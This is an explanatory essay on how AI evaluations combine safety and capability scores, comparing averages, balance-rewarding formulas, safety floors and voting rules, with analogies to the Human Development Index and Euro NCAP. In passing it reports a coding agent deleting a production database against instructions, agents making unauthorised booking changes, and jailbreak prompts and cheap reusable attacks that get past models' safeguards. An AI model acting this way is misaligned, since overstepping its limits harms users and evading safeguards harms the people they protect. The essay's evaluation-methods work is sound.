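Moving the zero of the safety scale doesn't change a ranking by weighted average, because every model's total changes by the same amount, but it can change the winner under the geometric mean. For example, C overtakes B if the evaluator sets zero at a refusal rate of about 35%. Taking the geometric mean of raw refusal rates therefore assumes, probably without the evaluator meaning to, that a model which refuses nothing does as much good as harm. That assumption is too favorable to a model that could help someone make a nerve agent.

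### Libra-Leaderboard

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a public ranking of language models that rewards balance between safety and capability. Its first release tested 26 models from 14 organisations on 57 safety datasets. These contain openly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, attempts to override a model's instructions, and harmless requests that an over-cautious model might refuse.

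The team compared three formulas for combining safety and capability. They rejected the simple average because it gives as much credit for raising one score and ignoring the other as for raising both. The second candidate, the root mean square, has the same fault in a worse form. At A it lets half a point of capability make up for a lost point of safety, and it would have widened A's lead over B. They chose the third,

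$$L = 1-\sqrt{\frac{(1-S)^2+(1-C)^2}{2}},$$

which measures how far a model is from the ideal point, where safety and capability are both 1. It takes each metric's shortfall from perfection, finds the root mean square of the two shortfalls, and subtracts the result from 1. Squaring makes the larger shortfall dominate. For A, the shortfalls are 0.50 and 0.02, and the score is 0.65. B scores 0.73 and C scores 0.64, so B wins here as it does under the geometric mean.

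The two rules differ much more in what they reward. Libra's exchange rate is the ratio of the shortfalls, $(1-S)/(1-C)$. At A this is 0.50/0.02, so a small improvement in safety raises the score 25 times as much as an equal improvement in capability. Under the geometric mean, it raises the score about twice as much.

A developer who wanted a higher Libra score for A would put little effort into improving its capability. But the figure of 25 is due more to A's near-perfect capability than to its poor safety. If the evaluator switched to harder capability tests and A scored 0.60, the ratio would fall to 0.50/0.40, or 1.25, although A would be no safer. The ideal point is a perfect result on whichever tests the evaluator uses, so the exchange rate changes whenever the tests get easier or harder.

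Libra's rule still lets capability make up for a good deal of lost safety. A model with perfect capability and safety of 0.5 scores 0.65, the same as a model with 0.65 on both. A model with perfect capability and no safety would score 0.29, compared with 0 under the geometric mean. At moderate levels, though, Libra's rule is stricter than the geometric mean. To reach a total of 0.80, a model with perfect capability needs safety of at least 0.72 under Libra's rule, 0.64 under the geometric mean and 0.60 under the simple average.

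The formula is weakest where safety is already high, because it squares each shortfall, and a small shortfall squared adds almost nothing to a larger one. If a model with capability of 0.90 goes from refusing 99.9% of harmful requests to refusing 99%, it carries out ten times as many of them. An equal-weight average falls by 0.0045, but Libra's score falls by only about 0.0003, and a capability gain of 0.05 percentage points would offset that. This might not matter much for scam emails, but for requests where one success in a thousand is dangerous, a rule that rewards balance can be worse than a plain average.

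The symmetry between the metrics also affected incentives in the first release. The version of the paper published the following year (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports average safety scores from 0.90 for Claude 3.5 Haiku down to 0.55 for Mistral 7B. Capability scores were more spread out, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Any model with capability below 0.55 was therefore further from perfect on capability than on safety. The developers of these weaker models would have gained more from a point of capability than from a point of safety, although the leaderboard was meant to draw attention to safety.

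Haonan Li describes the intention a little differently in MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025), an article from the university that hosts his start-up, LibrAI. He says the total "penalizes discrepancies between capability and safety scores", and that models should aim to reduce the gap. The formula doesn't quite penalise gaps, since raising either score always raises the total. If a model with 0.7 on both improves its capability to 0.9, the gap grows from 0 to 0.2, but the total still rises from 0.70 to 0.78. This is an advantage, because a rule that penalised gaps as such would let a developer gain by making a capable model worse.

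Libra's safety score is itself a plain average, so strong results can offset failures before the balance formula applies. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.80 on safety despite scoring zero on two of the adversarial datasets, DangerousQA and HarmfulQA from the Red-Eval collection. Perfect scores on both would have raised that average by only about 0.035. A reader who saw only the average would not know about the zeros. The zeros may exaggerate the weakness, though, because most of the dataset scores are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that each rests on about 20 prompts.

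Li and colleagues planned to update the tests every quarter and release only the previous round's prompts, so that developers couldn't train on questions still in use. Their published rankings cover models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have since overtaken, so they don't show which current model is safest. The leaderboard is still of interest for its formula.

### The Human Development Index

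Economists had already argued over a switch from an average to a balance-rewarding score, in a dispute about countries. The Human Development Index of the United Nations Development Programme combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the formulas before and after the change. The index first rescales each indicator between fixed lower and upper bounds, using the logarithm of income. Calling the rescaled values $I_L$, $I_S$ and $I_Y$, the old and new formulas are

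$$H_{\text{old}} = \frac{I_L + I_S + I_Y}{3}, \qquad H_{\text{new}} = (I_L\, I_S\, I_Y)^{1/3}.$$

The new version of the Human Development Index, introduced in 2010, gives most credit for progress on whatever a country lacks most. Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, objected to how it traded off one component against another. He argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the change had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would probably not realise it.

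Under either formula, the money value of an extra year of life is the extra income that would raise the index by the same amount. Switching to the geometric mean multiplies this value by $I_Y/I_L$, the income index divided by the longevity index. In a poor country with an income index of 0.2 and a longevity index of 0.5, the value falls by 60%. In a rich country where both are about 0.95, it hardly changes. The old formula already put a lower money value on a year of life in poor countries, because it used the logarithm of income, and the new one widened the difference.

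In his VoxEU column, *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion calls this choice puzzling after twenty reports that were clearly meant to put a high value on health. In the journal version of his paper, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he adds that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic return. He didn't object to rewarding balance as such. His alternative index also makes trade-offs depend on a country's position, but at rates he found easier to defend.

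Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi drew on Ravallion's work to argue that the new formula made Africa look much worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for the United Nations office that produces the index. He argued that critics should judge a method by whether it makes sense, regardless of how it makes any region look. Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, later defended the revised index at greater length and attributed its popularity to its simple picture of development.

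Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found Rodríguez's defence inconsistent. Rodríguez had called the trade-offs irrelevant to the index and thought it incorrect even to calculate them, but he had also criticised the old index for keeping its trade-offs constant. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because if constant trade-offs were a good reason to abandon the old formula, the trade-offs in the new one are fair grounds for criticising it. However, Rodríguez is right that a region's fall in the ranking is not evidence of a mistake.

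*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later article, finds that the kind of index Ravallion preferred has more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but produces less sensible rankings. It traces poor trade-offs and poor rankings to different axioms and shows how to build an index that avoids both. An AI evaluator who checks only a scoring rule's trade-offs, or only its rankings, could therefore miss the other fault.

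Ravallion's objection applies to AI models almost unchanged. Under the geometric mean, making up for a lost point of safety takes 1.96 points of capability at A but only 0.56 at C, so the developer of a weak model can offset a loss of safety with a small gain in capability. This is reasonable if a weak model's failures do less damage, as the derivation from net benefit assumes. It is harder to justify for harms that need little capability. An abusive reply to a child is about as bad from a small model as from a large one, just as a year of life is worth no less to someone in a poor country than to someone in a rich one.

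### Zeros, pools and double counting

A composite safety score for twelve language models shows how easily a geometric mean can go wrong in practice. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested the models with harmful requests, first plainly worded and then wrapped in published jailbreak prompts, which are texts designed to get round a model's safeguards. For readers who want one number, Pal combined four sub-scores:

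- the share of wrapped requests that succeed;
- the share of confused replies that are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance;
- the rise in successful attacks when the requests are wrapped;
- the gap between success on cybercrime and success on requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Pal scaled each from 0 to 100 across the twelve models and took the geometric mean. The result was about 95 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, 58 for Mixtral 8x7B and 0 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Pal offers the composite only as a description of these models and warns about its faults.

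The scaling makes the top score look better than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 because it did best of the twelve models on every part, but it still carried out 9.4% of the wrapped requests.

The worst model on any one part gets a zero there, which makes its total zero. Qwen2.5-0.5B carried out 70.8% of wrapped requests, the highest share. Llama-3.2-1B came next with 65.6% and had a total of about 20. If Pal had left Qwen out, Llama would have been the worst on that part, and its total would have dropped to 0 even with the same replies. Changing the pool also moves scores under an arithmetic mean, but a zero on one part doesn't cancel the scores on the other three. The Human Development Index and *Language2Drive* both avoid the problem because adding a country or a driving model doesn't change the other scores.

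Even with fixed bounds, an equal-weight geometric mean of safety and capability is sensitive near zero. Raising safety from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the total by 41%, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 increases it by about half a percent. On a test of 100 prompts, each of those changes is a single reply. An evaluator can replace zeros with a small number, but the total then depends on which number they choose. With perfect capability, replacing a zero with 0.01 gives a total of 0.10, and replacing it with 0.0001 gives 0.01.

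The third fault is double counting. Across the twelve models, the share of wrapped requests that succeed has a correlation of 0.996 with the rise that wrapping causes, because few plain requests succeed and the two figures are nearly the same number. If $x$ stands for both, and $y$ and $z$ for the remaining sub-scores, the composite becomes

$$(x \cdot x \cdot y \cdot z)^{1/4} = x^{1/2}\,y^{1/4}\,z^{1/4}.$$

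Success under attack gets half the weight instead of a quarter. The rise in compliance from plain to wrapped harmful requests is also a poor measure of safety by itself, because a model that carried out every request of both kinds would show no rise and get full marks on that part.

In that case the forced zero would be useful, because the model would also be the worst on successful attacks and its total would rightly be 0. Whether one total failure should reduce a model's total to zero depends on what it failed at. Pal's formula gives the same zero to a model that helps everyone who asks for a nerve agent, which may well deserve it, and to the model with the most confused replies in a group of twelve, which doesn't.

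## The case for safety floors and vetoes

With both averages and scores that reward balance, enough extra capability can nearly always make up for a lost point of safety, though the amount needed differs. Defenders of non-compensatory rules think no amount of capability should make up for certain failures.

One argument for safety floors and vetoes is that an average can hide a rare but severe failure. Suppose one AI agent completes 999 of 1,000 customer requests and deletes the customer's records on the last one. Another completes 995 and gives up on five without doing any damage. The first agent has the higher success rate, 99.9% against 99.5%, yet few companies would prefer it. An evaluator could correct for this by giving deletions a huge negative weight, but would then have to put a number on the damage, and nobody has a credible number for the worst harms.

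Averaging is even harder to justify when the harm is irreversible. A developer can patch a model that writes bad code, and later gains can make up for the loss, but they can't make up for a disaster that nobody can undo. If the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year, the chance of one within fifty years is about 40%, and good results in the meantime don't reduce it.

The people who are harmed are also often not the people who benefit. If a model helps a fraudster empty a pensioner's account but also helps programmers elsewhere write code faster, a combined score lets the programmers' gain offset the safety failure, even though the pensioner gets nothing from it. A company can reasonably risk its own data for a better tool, but it has much less justification for risking the lives of people who will never use the model, including most potential victims of a biological attack.

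Societies impose small risks on strangers for convenience, as they do with roads. A defender of floors can accept this, because societies also limit such risks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US aviation regulator has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target allows some risk, and an airline that meets it can still trade comfort against cost. A floor for AI models would likewise limit how much safety can be traded for capability, without giving safety infinite value.

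### Floors, lexicographic priority and worst results

A safety floor excludes every model whose safety score is below a set minimum and ranks the rest on their other results. Of three hypothetical models, A (capability 0.98, safety 0.50), B (capability 0.74, safety 0.72) and C (capability 0.50, safety 0.90), only C meets a floor of 0.80. C therefore ranks first with about half of A's capability, and A would stay excluded however much its capability improved.

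The net-benefit formula can produce a floor of this kind. In the earlier example where damage grew in proportion to capability, at 5,000 times the rate of benefit, every model with a refusal rate below 0.80 did net harm. So weighing harm against benefit can justify excluding a model. But the formula doesn't justify ignoring differences in safety among the models that pass, because it still gives credit for extra safety above 0.80. Under a floor, no gain in capability makes up for falling below 0.80, but safety above that level doesn't affect the ranking. A model at 0.90 can therefore give up ten points of safety for a hundredth of a point of capability and move up.

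The floor also determines which model wins, much as the weight does in an average. Model A comes first if the floor is 0.50 or lower, B if it is between 0.50 and 0.72, and C if it is between 0.72 and 0.90. No model passes a floor above 0.90.

Lexicographic priority ranks models by safety and uses capability only to break ties, which makes safety a dictator in Arrow's sense. It ranks the models C, B, A. Developers have a reason to keep improving safety because every point counts, but capability hardly ever affects the ranking because exact ties are rare. The ranking can also depend on differences smaller than the measurement error. On a test of 400 prompts, a refusal rate of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead may be due to chance.

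An evaluator might therefore treat small differences in safety as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose X has safety of 0.90 and capability of 0.80, Y has 0.91 and 0.70, Z has 0.92 and 0.60, and any gap in safety under 0.015 counts as a tie. X beats Y on capability, Y beats Z on capability, and Z beats X on safety. Sorting models into fixed safety bands prevents this, but then a single reply can put two nearly identical models in different bands.

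A worst-result rule scores a model by its lowest result. Applied to safety and capability together, it is the extreme case of a score that rewards balance, and it ranks B first. The rule makes more sense within safety, where it stops good results on hate speech from hiding bad ones on explosives. But it ignores everything except the lowest result, as regrading the AI Safety Index by worst domain showed.

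| Rule | Ranking | Can capability make up for lost safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.80 | C only | Never below the floor; above it, any gain is enough |
| Lexicographic priority | C, B, A | Never |
| Worst of the two results | B, then A and C tied | Not when safety is the lower result |

Economists worked out much of the theory for country rankings. Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo's *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries* (2009) starts from the axioms behind the usual weighted sum. Index builders generally intend a weight to express how important an indicator is, but in a sum it sets how much of a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. For a weight to express importance alone, the rule has to count only whether a country is ahead on each indicator and ignore by how much. Munda and Nardo's alternative compares pairs of countries in this way.

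Their kind of non-compensation is weaker than a veto. A huge lead on one indicator can't make up for a deficit on another, but a country that does terribly on one indicator can still win by being slightly ahead on most of the rest. An AI index with nine capability metrics and one safety metric would have the same problem. The ELECTRE methods, an older family of decision rules that Bernard Roy began, address it with a veto under which no option can outrank a rival that is better by more than a set margin on a vital criterion. With a margin of 0.15 on safety, neither A nor B could outrank C. Because this veto only compares models with each other, it would not stop any of them if all were equally dangerous, whereas a floor would stop them all.

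### Leaving safety out of the total

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton keep safety out of their total score for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases. One of the failures they cite is a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They define twelve metrics under four headings: consistency (whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes with faults and rephrased instructions), predictability (whether its confidence matches its success) and safety.

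The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general assistant tasks. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, and the group used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each agent tried each task five times, and a language model judged whether it had broken rules, for example by changing a booking without authorisation or refunding the wrong amount. The safety score is

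$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

where a violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The overall reliability score is the plain average of the other three headings.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because violations are rare but extreme. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were averaged equally with the other three components, those catastrophes would lower the total by only 0.0025, and a 0.01 gain in consistency would offset them. They therefore report safety separately and treat any deterioration in it as breaking a hard constraint.

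However, the safety score is itself compensatory. Four minor violations weigh the same as one grave one, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a grave violation in 1%. A floor on this score would treat the two agents alike, although the argument from rare extremes is a reason to distinguish them. The separate severity metric also lets minor violations mask grave ones. It averages over only the tasks with a violation, so an agent that adds nine minor violations to one grave one improves from 0 to about 0.68. An evaluator who wants a real veto needs a separate limit on the rate of grave violations.

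Leaving safety out can also hide improvement. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, but the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most of their remaining violations were low or moderate in severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The group suggests that an organisation could require minimum levels of safety and consistency before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to real use. It also warns that companies could use reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early if they treat a good score as sufficient.

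### Counting only safe successes

Robotics researchers apply the veto to each task instead of to the whole system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of work on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, argues that neither capability nor safety can substitute for the other. Its main joint measure is the safe-success rate,

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{trials completed with no unacceptable violation}}{\text{all trials}}.$$

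A robot that delivers the cup but hits someone's hand on the way gets nothing for that trial.

A safety veto can change the results a good deal. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) examined 18,000 runs by robot-control models that act on camera images and written instructions. In 3,324 runs, the robot completed the task but broke a safety rule. These runs were 22% of all successes, which implies that the success rate falls from roughly 84% to roughly 65% when unsafe runs don't count. The models' success rankings only weakly predicted their safety rankings.

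The measure also avoids the main problem with counting violations alone, which is that a robot can break no rules simply by not moving. *SafeStage* (2026) prefers safe success for this reason, and notes that a robot can also keep its violation rate low by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of a task. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports a "vacuous-safe share", the proportion of runs that count as safe only because the robot never engaged with the task.

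But the safe-success rate gives a dangerous success the same zero as a harmless failure. Suppose one robot completes 80% of its tasks safely and 10% unsafely, while another completes 75%, all safely, and stops without harm on the rest. The first robot scores higher, 80% against 75%, although it endangers somebody in one task out of ten. Averaging over tasks turns the veto into an ordinary deduction, as it does with the guardrail rule in AutomationBench-AA. Evaluators can fix this by publishing the outcomes separately. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents on 73 aircraft emergency tasks, divides all runs into successful, safe but incomplete, and unsafe. The survey also splits unsafe runs by whether the robot completed the task.

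A stricter version requires agents to be safe across repeated attempts. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests that they can't fulfil in the obvious way without crossing a safety boundary. Each agent tries each task five times and passes only if all five attempts are safe, on the grounds that even one violation can badly hurt the user or someone else. If each attempt has an independent 95% chance of being safe, the agent passes only 77% of tasks. To pass 95% of tasks, it needs to be safe on 99% of attempts. An agent that always stops to ask the user would get a perfect score, so this result needs to be reported with a completion rate.

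A veto can't distinguish between models if all their successful runs break a rule. This happened on one task in *SafeVLA-Bench*, moving an object from a drawer to a counter. The problem may lie in how the researchers designed the task.

### A floor for safeguards

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, proposed a floor called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards and published a ranking of how well four AI models' safeguards resist deliberate misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the models by what it would cost an attacker to find a reusable way past the safeguards, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

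FAR.AI found no attack that worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. For Grok, it cost $58 across all fields and $24 for cybersecurity alone.

These results are another reason for safety floors. A determined attacker who is refused by one model can try another, so what they can get depends largely on the most weakly guarded model within reach. Averaging the four models' results or praising the best-guarded one would hide this. Also, when a buyer picks a weakly guarded model because it codes well, any harm falls mostly on strangers.

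The Minimal Standard requires a model to withstand known types of attack, and it relies only on defences that other leading developers already use. This makes it hard for a company to call the floor impossible to meet. The floor is also set by an outside body, unlike a threshold that a company sets for itself. A model that fails is open to methods that its peers already stop, but FAR.AI cautions that a model that passes could still fall to an attack that nobody tried. Likewise, the $14,000 figure for the two best models is a lower bound that depends on how hard FAR.AI searched for attacks.

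A floor tied to what leading developers do today may be too low for the models they release next year. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable. The net-benefit formula shows why it matters how much safeguards strengthen. If damage grows with the square of capability instead of in proportion to it, and the other assumptions stay the same, a model does net harm whenever its refusal rate is below $1 - 0.2/C$. The break-even rate is 0.60 for a model with capability of 0.50, and 0.80 for one with capability of 1. A fixed floor would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

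### Euro NCAP's stars

Car safety ratings are the longest-running public example of a rule of this kind. Euro NCAP, the body that crash-tests new cars for European buyers, scores each car out of 100 in four stages: Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance, Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety. Under its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), Euro NCAP requires 80 points in every stage for five stars, 70 for four, and so on down to 40 for one. Euro NCAP calls this the "worst score principle". A car with full marks in three stages and 39 in Post-Crash Safety would get no stars, even with a weighted average of 93.9.

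Euro NCAP has weights, with half the total on Crash Protection, but uses them only to choose the best car in each class at the end of the year. It also has narrower vetoes, which it calls backstops. A car can't get five stars if a critical body region, such as a dummy's head or chest, gets the worst colour rating in a crash test. A car also earns no points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists unless it gets at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting those it hits.

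The rule allows some compensation, as up to five surplus points can move between adjacent stages. Good Crash Avoidance can therefore make up for a small shortfall in Crash Protection. Euro NCAP added this mainly to make the ratings more stable, and partly because technology in neighbouring stages can address the same crashes. It rounds stage scores down, so 79.9 becomes 79, and without these transfers a trivial difference in one test could lower a car's rating by a star.

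Within a stage, points add up. Autotouring (2026), a Luxembourg motoring magazine, describes how this helped the BMW iX3, which scored 73, 82, 86 and 95 in the four stages. The 86 for Crash Protection includes only 64% for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and 17% for protecting their pelvises. Strong results in side and frontal impacts made up for these low scores. The car got five stars, partly because Euro NCAP is phasing in the thresholds and requires only 60 in Safe Driving this year. From 2028, the iX3's 73 in that stage would earn four stars, unless BMW made its optional steering assistance standard.

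Euro NCAP has moved away from a worst-result rule at the lower level. Its older method scored adult protection by the worst body region of the driver or front passenger. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that the new method scores each seat separately, because the tests now put dummies of different sizes in the same seat and separate scores give a more detailed picture. An AI index could copy the scheme as a whole, which uses a minimum where the failures are of different kinds and a sum where many noisy measurements bear on the same question.

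Carmakers have responded to the thresholds, though the evidence is mostly a handful of cases. When Euro NCAP retested older cars in 2017, most fell to three stars and the Fiat Punto, on sale since 2005, became the first car to get none (Euro NCAP, *Fading Stars*, 2017). The Punto did well enough for at least two stars in three areas but scored no points in the fourth, because its only standard driver assistance was a seatbelt reminder (Wheels24, 2017). Fiat stopped selling the Punto eight months later (Auto Express, *Fiat Panda gets “shocking” zero-star NCAP crash test rating*), though after twelve years it was probably near its end anyway. The Panda is a clearer case. It missed five stars at its launch because side airbags and stability control weren't standard on every version. Parkers, a car-buying guide, reports that Fiat responded by extending stability control across the range.

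Less encouragingly, some carmakers sell the missing equipment as an extra. The Kia Stonic had three stars as standard and five with an optional safety pack, according to the magazine Autocar. When Renault updated the electric Zoe, it replaced side airbags that protected the head and chest with ones that protected only the chest, and a retest in 2021 gave the car no stars (Autovista24, *Renault Zoe scores zero stars in latest Euro NCAP testing*). So a safety floor works only while someone keeps testing, and an AI developer can change a model after its test far more easily than Renault could change a car.

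Parkers also criticises the Punto's zero-star rating and thinks it disingenuous to imply that a new Punto was dangerous. The complaint is fair insofar as the rating hides two-star results in other parts of the assessment. Autocar reports that every car in the two batches before the Punto's had five stars, so buyers could not use the stars to tell which of those cars was safest. Euro NCAP has responded by repeatedly raising the thresholds.

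*Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity* cites research by Lie and Tingvall, who found that cars with better ratings had lower rates of severe and fatal injury in real crashes, but not of minor injury. Their 2002 research predates the four-area scheme, so it supports the crash tests more than the rule for combining results.

### Passing by luck

A floor turns a small difference in measured score into a large difference in outcome, and tests with a few hundred prompts are too imprecise to measure such small differences reliably. Suppose the floor is 0.80 and a model's true pass rate is 0.78. On a test of 200 independent items, the model has about a 28% chance of getting the 160 passes it needs. If the developer may try five times with fresh items and keep the best result, the chance rises to about 80%. A model with a true pass rate of 0.82, which is above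 the floor, still fails a single test about 20% of the time.

The evaluator can demand a safety margin, such as 170 passes out of 200. The model at 0.78 then passes only about 1% of the time, or roughly 4% with five attempts. But the model at 0.82, which should pass, does so only one time in six. A longer test reduces both kinds of error but costs more. With 2,000 items and no margin, the model at 0.78 passes less than 2% of the time.

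Limits on retesting have a smaller downside. If the evaluator adds up all five attempts and requires 800 passes out of 1,000, the chance that the model at 0.78 clears the floor drops from 80% to about 7%. Earlier attempts shouldn't count against a developer who has really improved the model since, so the evaluator needs a rule about what counts as a new model. Otherwise a developer could make a trivial update to get another chance to pass by luck.

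Rare harms are much harder to test for. If a model passes $n$ independent trials with no failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A perfect result on the 400 requests in HarmBench is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.75%. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each. Even if all 130 runs were independent and free of violations, the true violation rate could be 2.3%. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests, an evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

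This weakens the case for floors on the harms that most deserve a veto, because those harms are the rarest and a pass rate can't show that a model meets the standard they call for. The calculation also assumes that the test items resemble real use, but an attacker searches for the worst case. FAR.AI's approach of measuring the effort needed to cause a failure suits such harms better. A floor based on a small test can still catch bad models reliably, because a model that fails 5% of the time will almost certainly fail at least once in 400 requests.

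### Failures inside a passing average

A floor on average safety stops capability from making up for lost safety, but one safety result can still make up for another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how this "safety compensation" arises in training. Developers often train a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score at or below zero, where any answer scoring above zero counts as unsafe. If one answer scores −10, far safer than required, and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though half its answers are unsafe.

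Peng and colleagues replace each harm score $c$ with $\max(c, 0)$, so extra caution in one answer cannot offset harm in another. Under this penalty, the example averages 2.5 and fails. In one experiment, they began with a model whose average harm score already met the limit, though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, because there was no violation to correct. Training with the new penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers. They tested the penalty on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, and concede that guaranteeing safety on every prompt is extremely hard and may be impossible.

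Pass-fail scoring has some of the same effect, since a very cautious refusal counts no more than an adequate one. But good results in some categories of harm can still hide failure in another. A model that refuses every request in four of five equal categories and none in the fifth averages 0.80 and clears the floor, even if the fifth category is biological weapons. A separate floor for each serious category would prevent this, but each additional floor is another chance for a good model to fail by accident. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 60% of the time. So it is better to set a few floors for the gravest harms, each based on a long test, than to set one for every available metric.

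At least one of those floors should be on over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything passes any floor on refusing harmful requests. Scale Labs ranks models on its FORTRESS leaderboard by how much risky content they produce. It prints the over-refusal score in brackets, but that score doesn't affect the ranking. If models had to refuse at least 80% of harmful requests and comply with at least 80% of harmless ones, Reflection's Beam would pass on its reported rates, and a model that refused everything would fail.

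Models that pass a floor still need to be ranked by some other rule. With a floor of 0.70, B and C both qualify. Ranking them on capability alone puts B first and leaves its developer no reason to make it safer. A weighted average with 60% on safety puts C first and keeps rewarding safety above the floor. A gain in capability can then offset a loss of safety again, but only between models that both meet the floor.

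## The case for letting metrics vote

Averages, balance-rewarding scores and worst-result rules all compare a number from one test with a number from another. This is hard to defend when one number is the share of harmful requests a model refuses, another is an Elo rating and a third is the cost in dollars of getting past a model's safeguards. Normalisation puts such results on one scale, but the choice of scale can decide which model wins. Voting rules avoid this choice by using only the order of the models on each metric. They treat each metric's ranking as a ballot and combine the ballots as in an election.

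In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) argue for combining benchmark results by voting and offer eight voting rules for doing so. Adding scores requires assuming that each score measures a real quantity and that a unit on one metric is worth a known amount on another. They also doubt that a good result on one task should make up for a bad result on another. Marc Lanctot and colleagues use voting theory and game theory in a framework for evaluating general AI agents.

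The best-known use of voting to rank language models is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a family of leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) calls averaging different metrics "dubious semantically" and ranks models by mean win rate instead.

### Three ways to count the ballots

Pairwise majority takes two models at a time and puts the one that is ahead on more metrics above the other. The Borda count, which goes back to the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, gives points for places. With $n$ models, the best on a metric gets $n-1$ points, the next $n-2$, and the last none. Mean win rate is the average share of rival models that a model beats across metrics. A model's Borda points on a metric are the number of rivals it beats there, so with $k$ metrics and no ties,

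$$\text{mean win rate} = \frac{\text{Borda points}}{k\,(n-1)}.$$

The divisor is the same for every model, so the two rules give the same ranking. Here are three new hypothetical models with their places on five metrics.

| Model | Coding | Science | Office work | Refusing harmful requests | Resisting attacks | Borda points | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1st | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 6 | 0.60 |
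| E | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 7 | 0.70 |
| F | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd | 2 | 0.20 |

Pairwise majority puts D first because D beats each rival on three of the five metrics. The Borda count puts E first because D loses two points for each last place on safety, while E loses only one for each second place on capability.

If F drops out, D has three Borda points and E has two, so D wins. F is worse than E on every metric, yet its presence changes which of the other two wins. The developer of E could exploit this by releasing a weaker version of E that is still safer than D. Min-max normalisation has the same fault. Pairwise majority doesn't, because F's results don't affect its comparison of D with E.

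### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule of this kind has some such fault. His theorem covers rules that combine the rankings of two or more voters over three or more options. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply it to benchmarks, with metrics as the voters and models as the options. No rule can meet all five of these conditions:

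- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of metric rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is a coherent ranking of all the models. If it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every metric puts A above B, so does the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Whether the result puts A above B depends only on how each metric orders those two, and not on any third model.
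- **Non-dictatorship.** No single metric settles every comparison whatever the others show.

The Borda count fails independence, as F showed. Pairwise majority fails social ordering because its results can form a cycle. Ranking strictly by one safety metric meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, because that metric is the dictator.

Non-dictatorship matters less here than in politics because metrics, unlike citizens, have no claim to be heard. An evaluator who lets one safety metric decide everything therefore wrongs no one. The objections to doing so are the practical ones already raised against lexicographic priority.

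### Cycles and flips in real results

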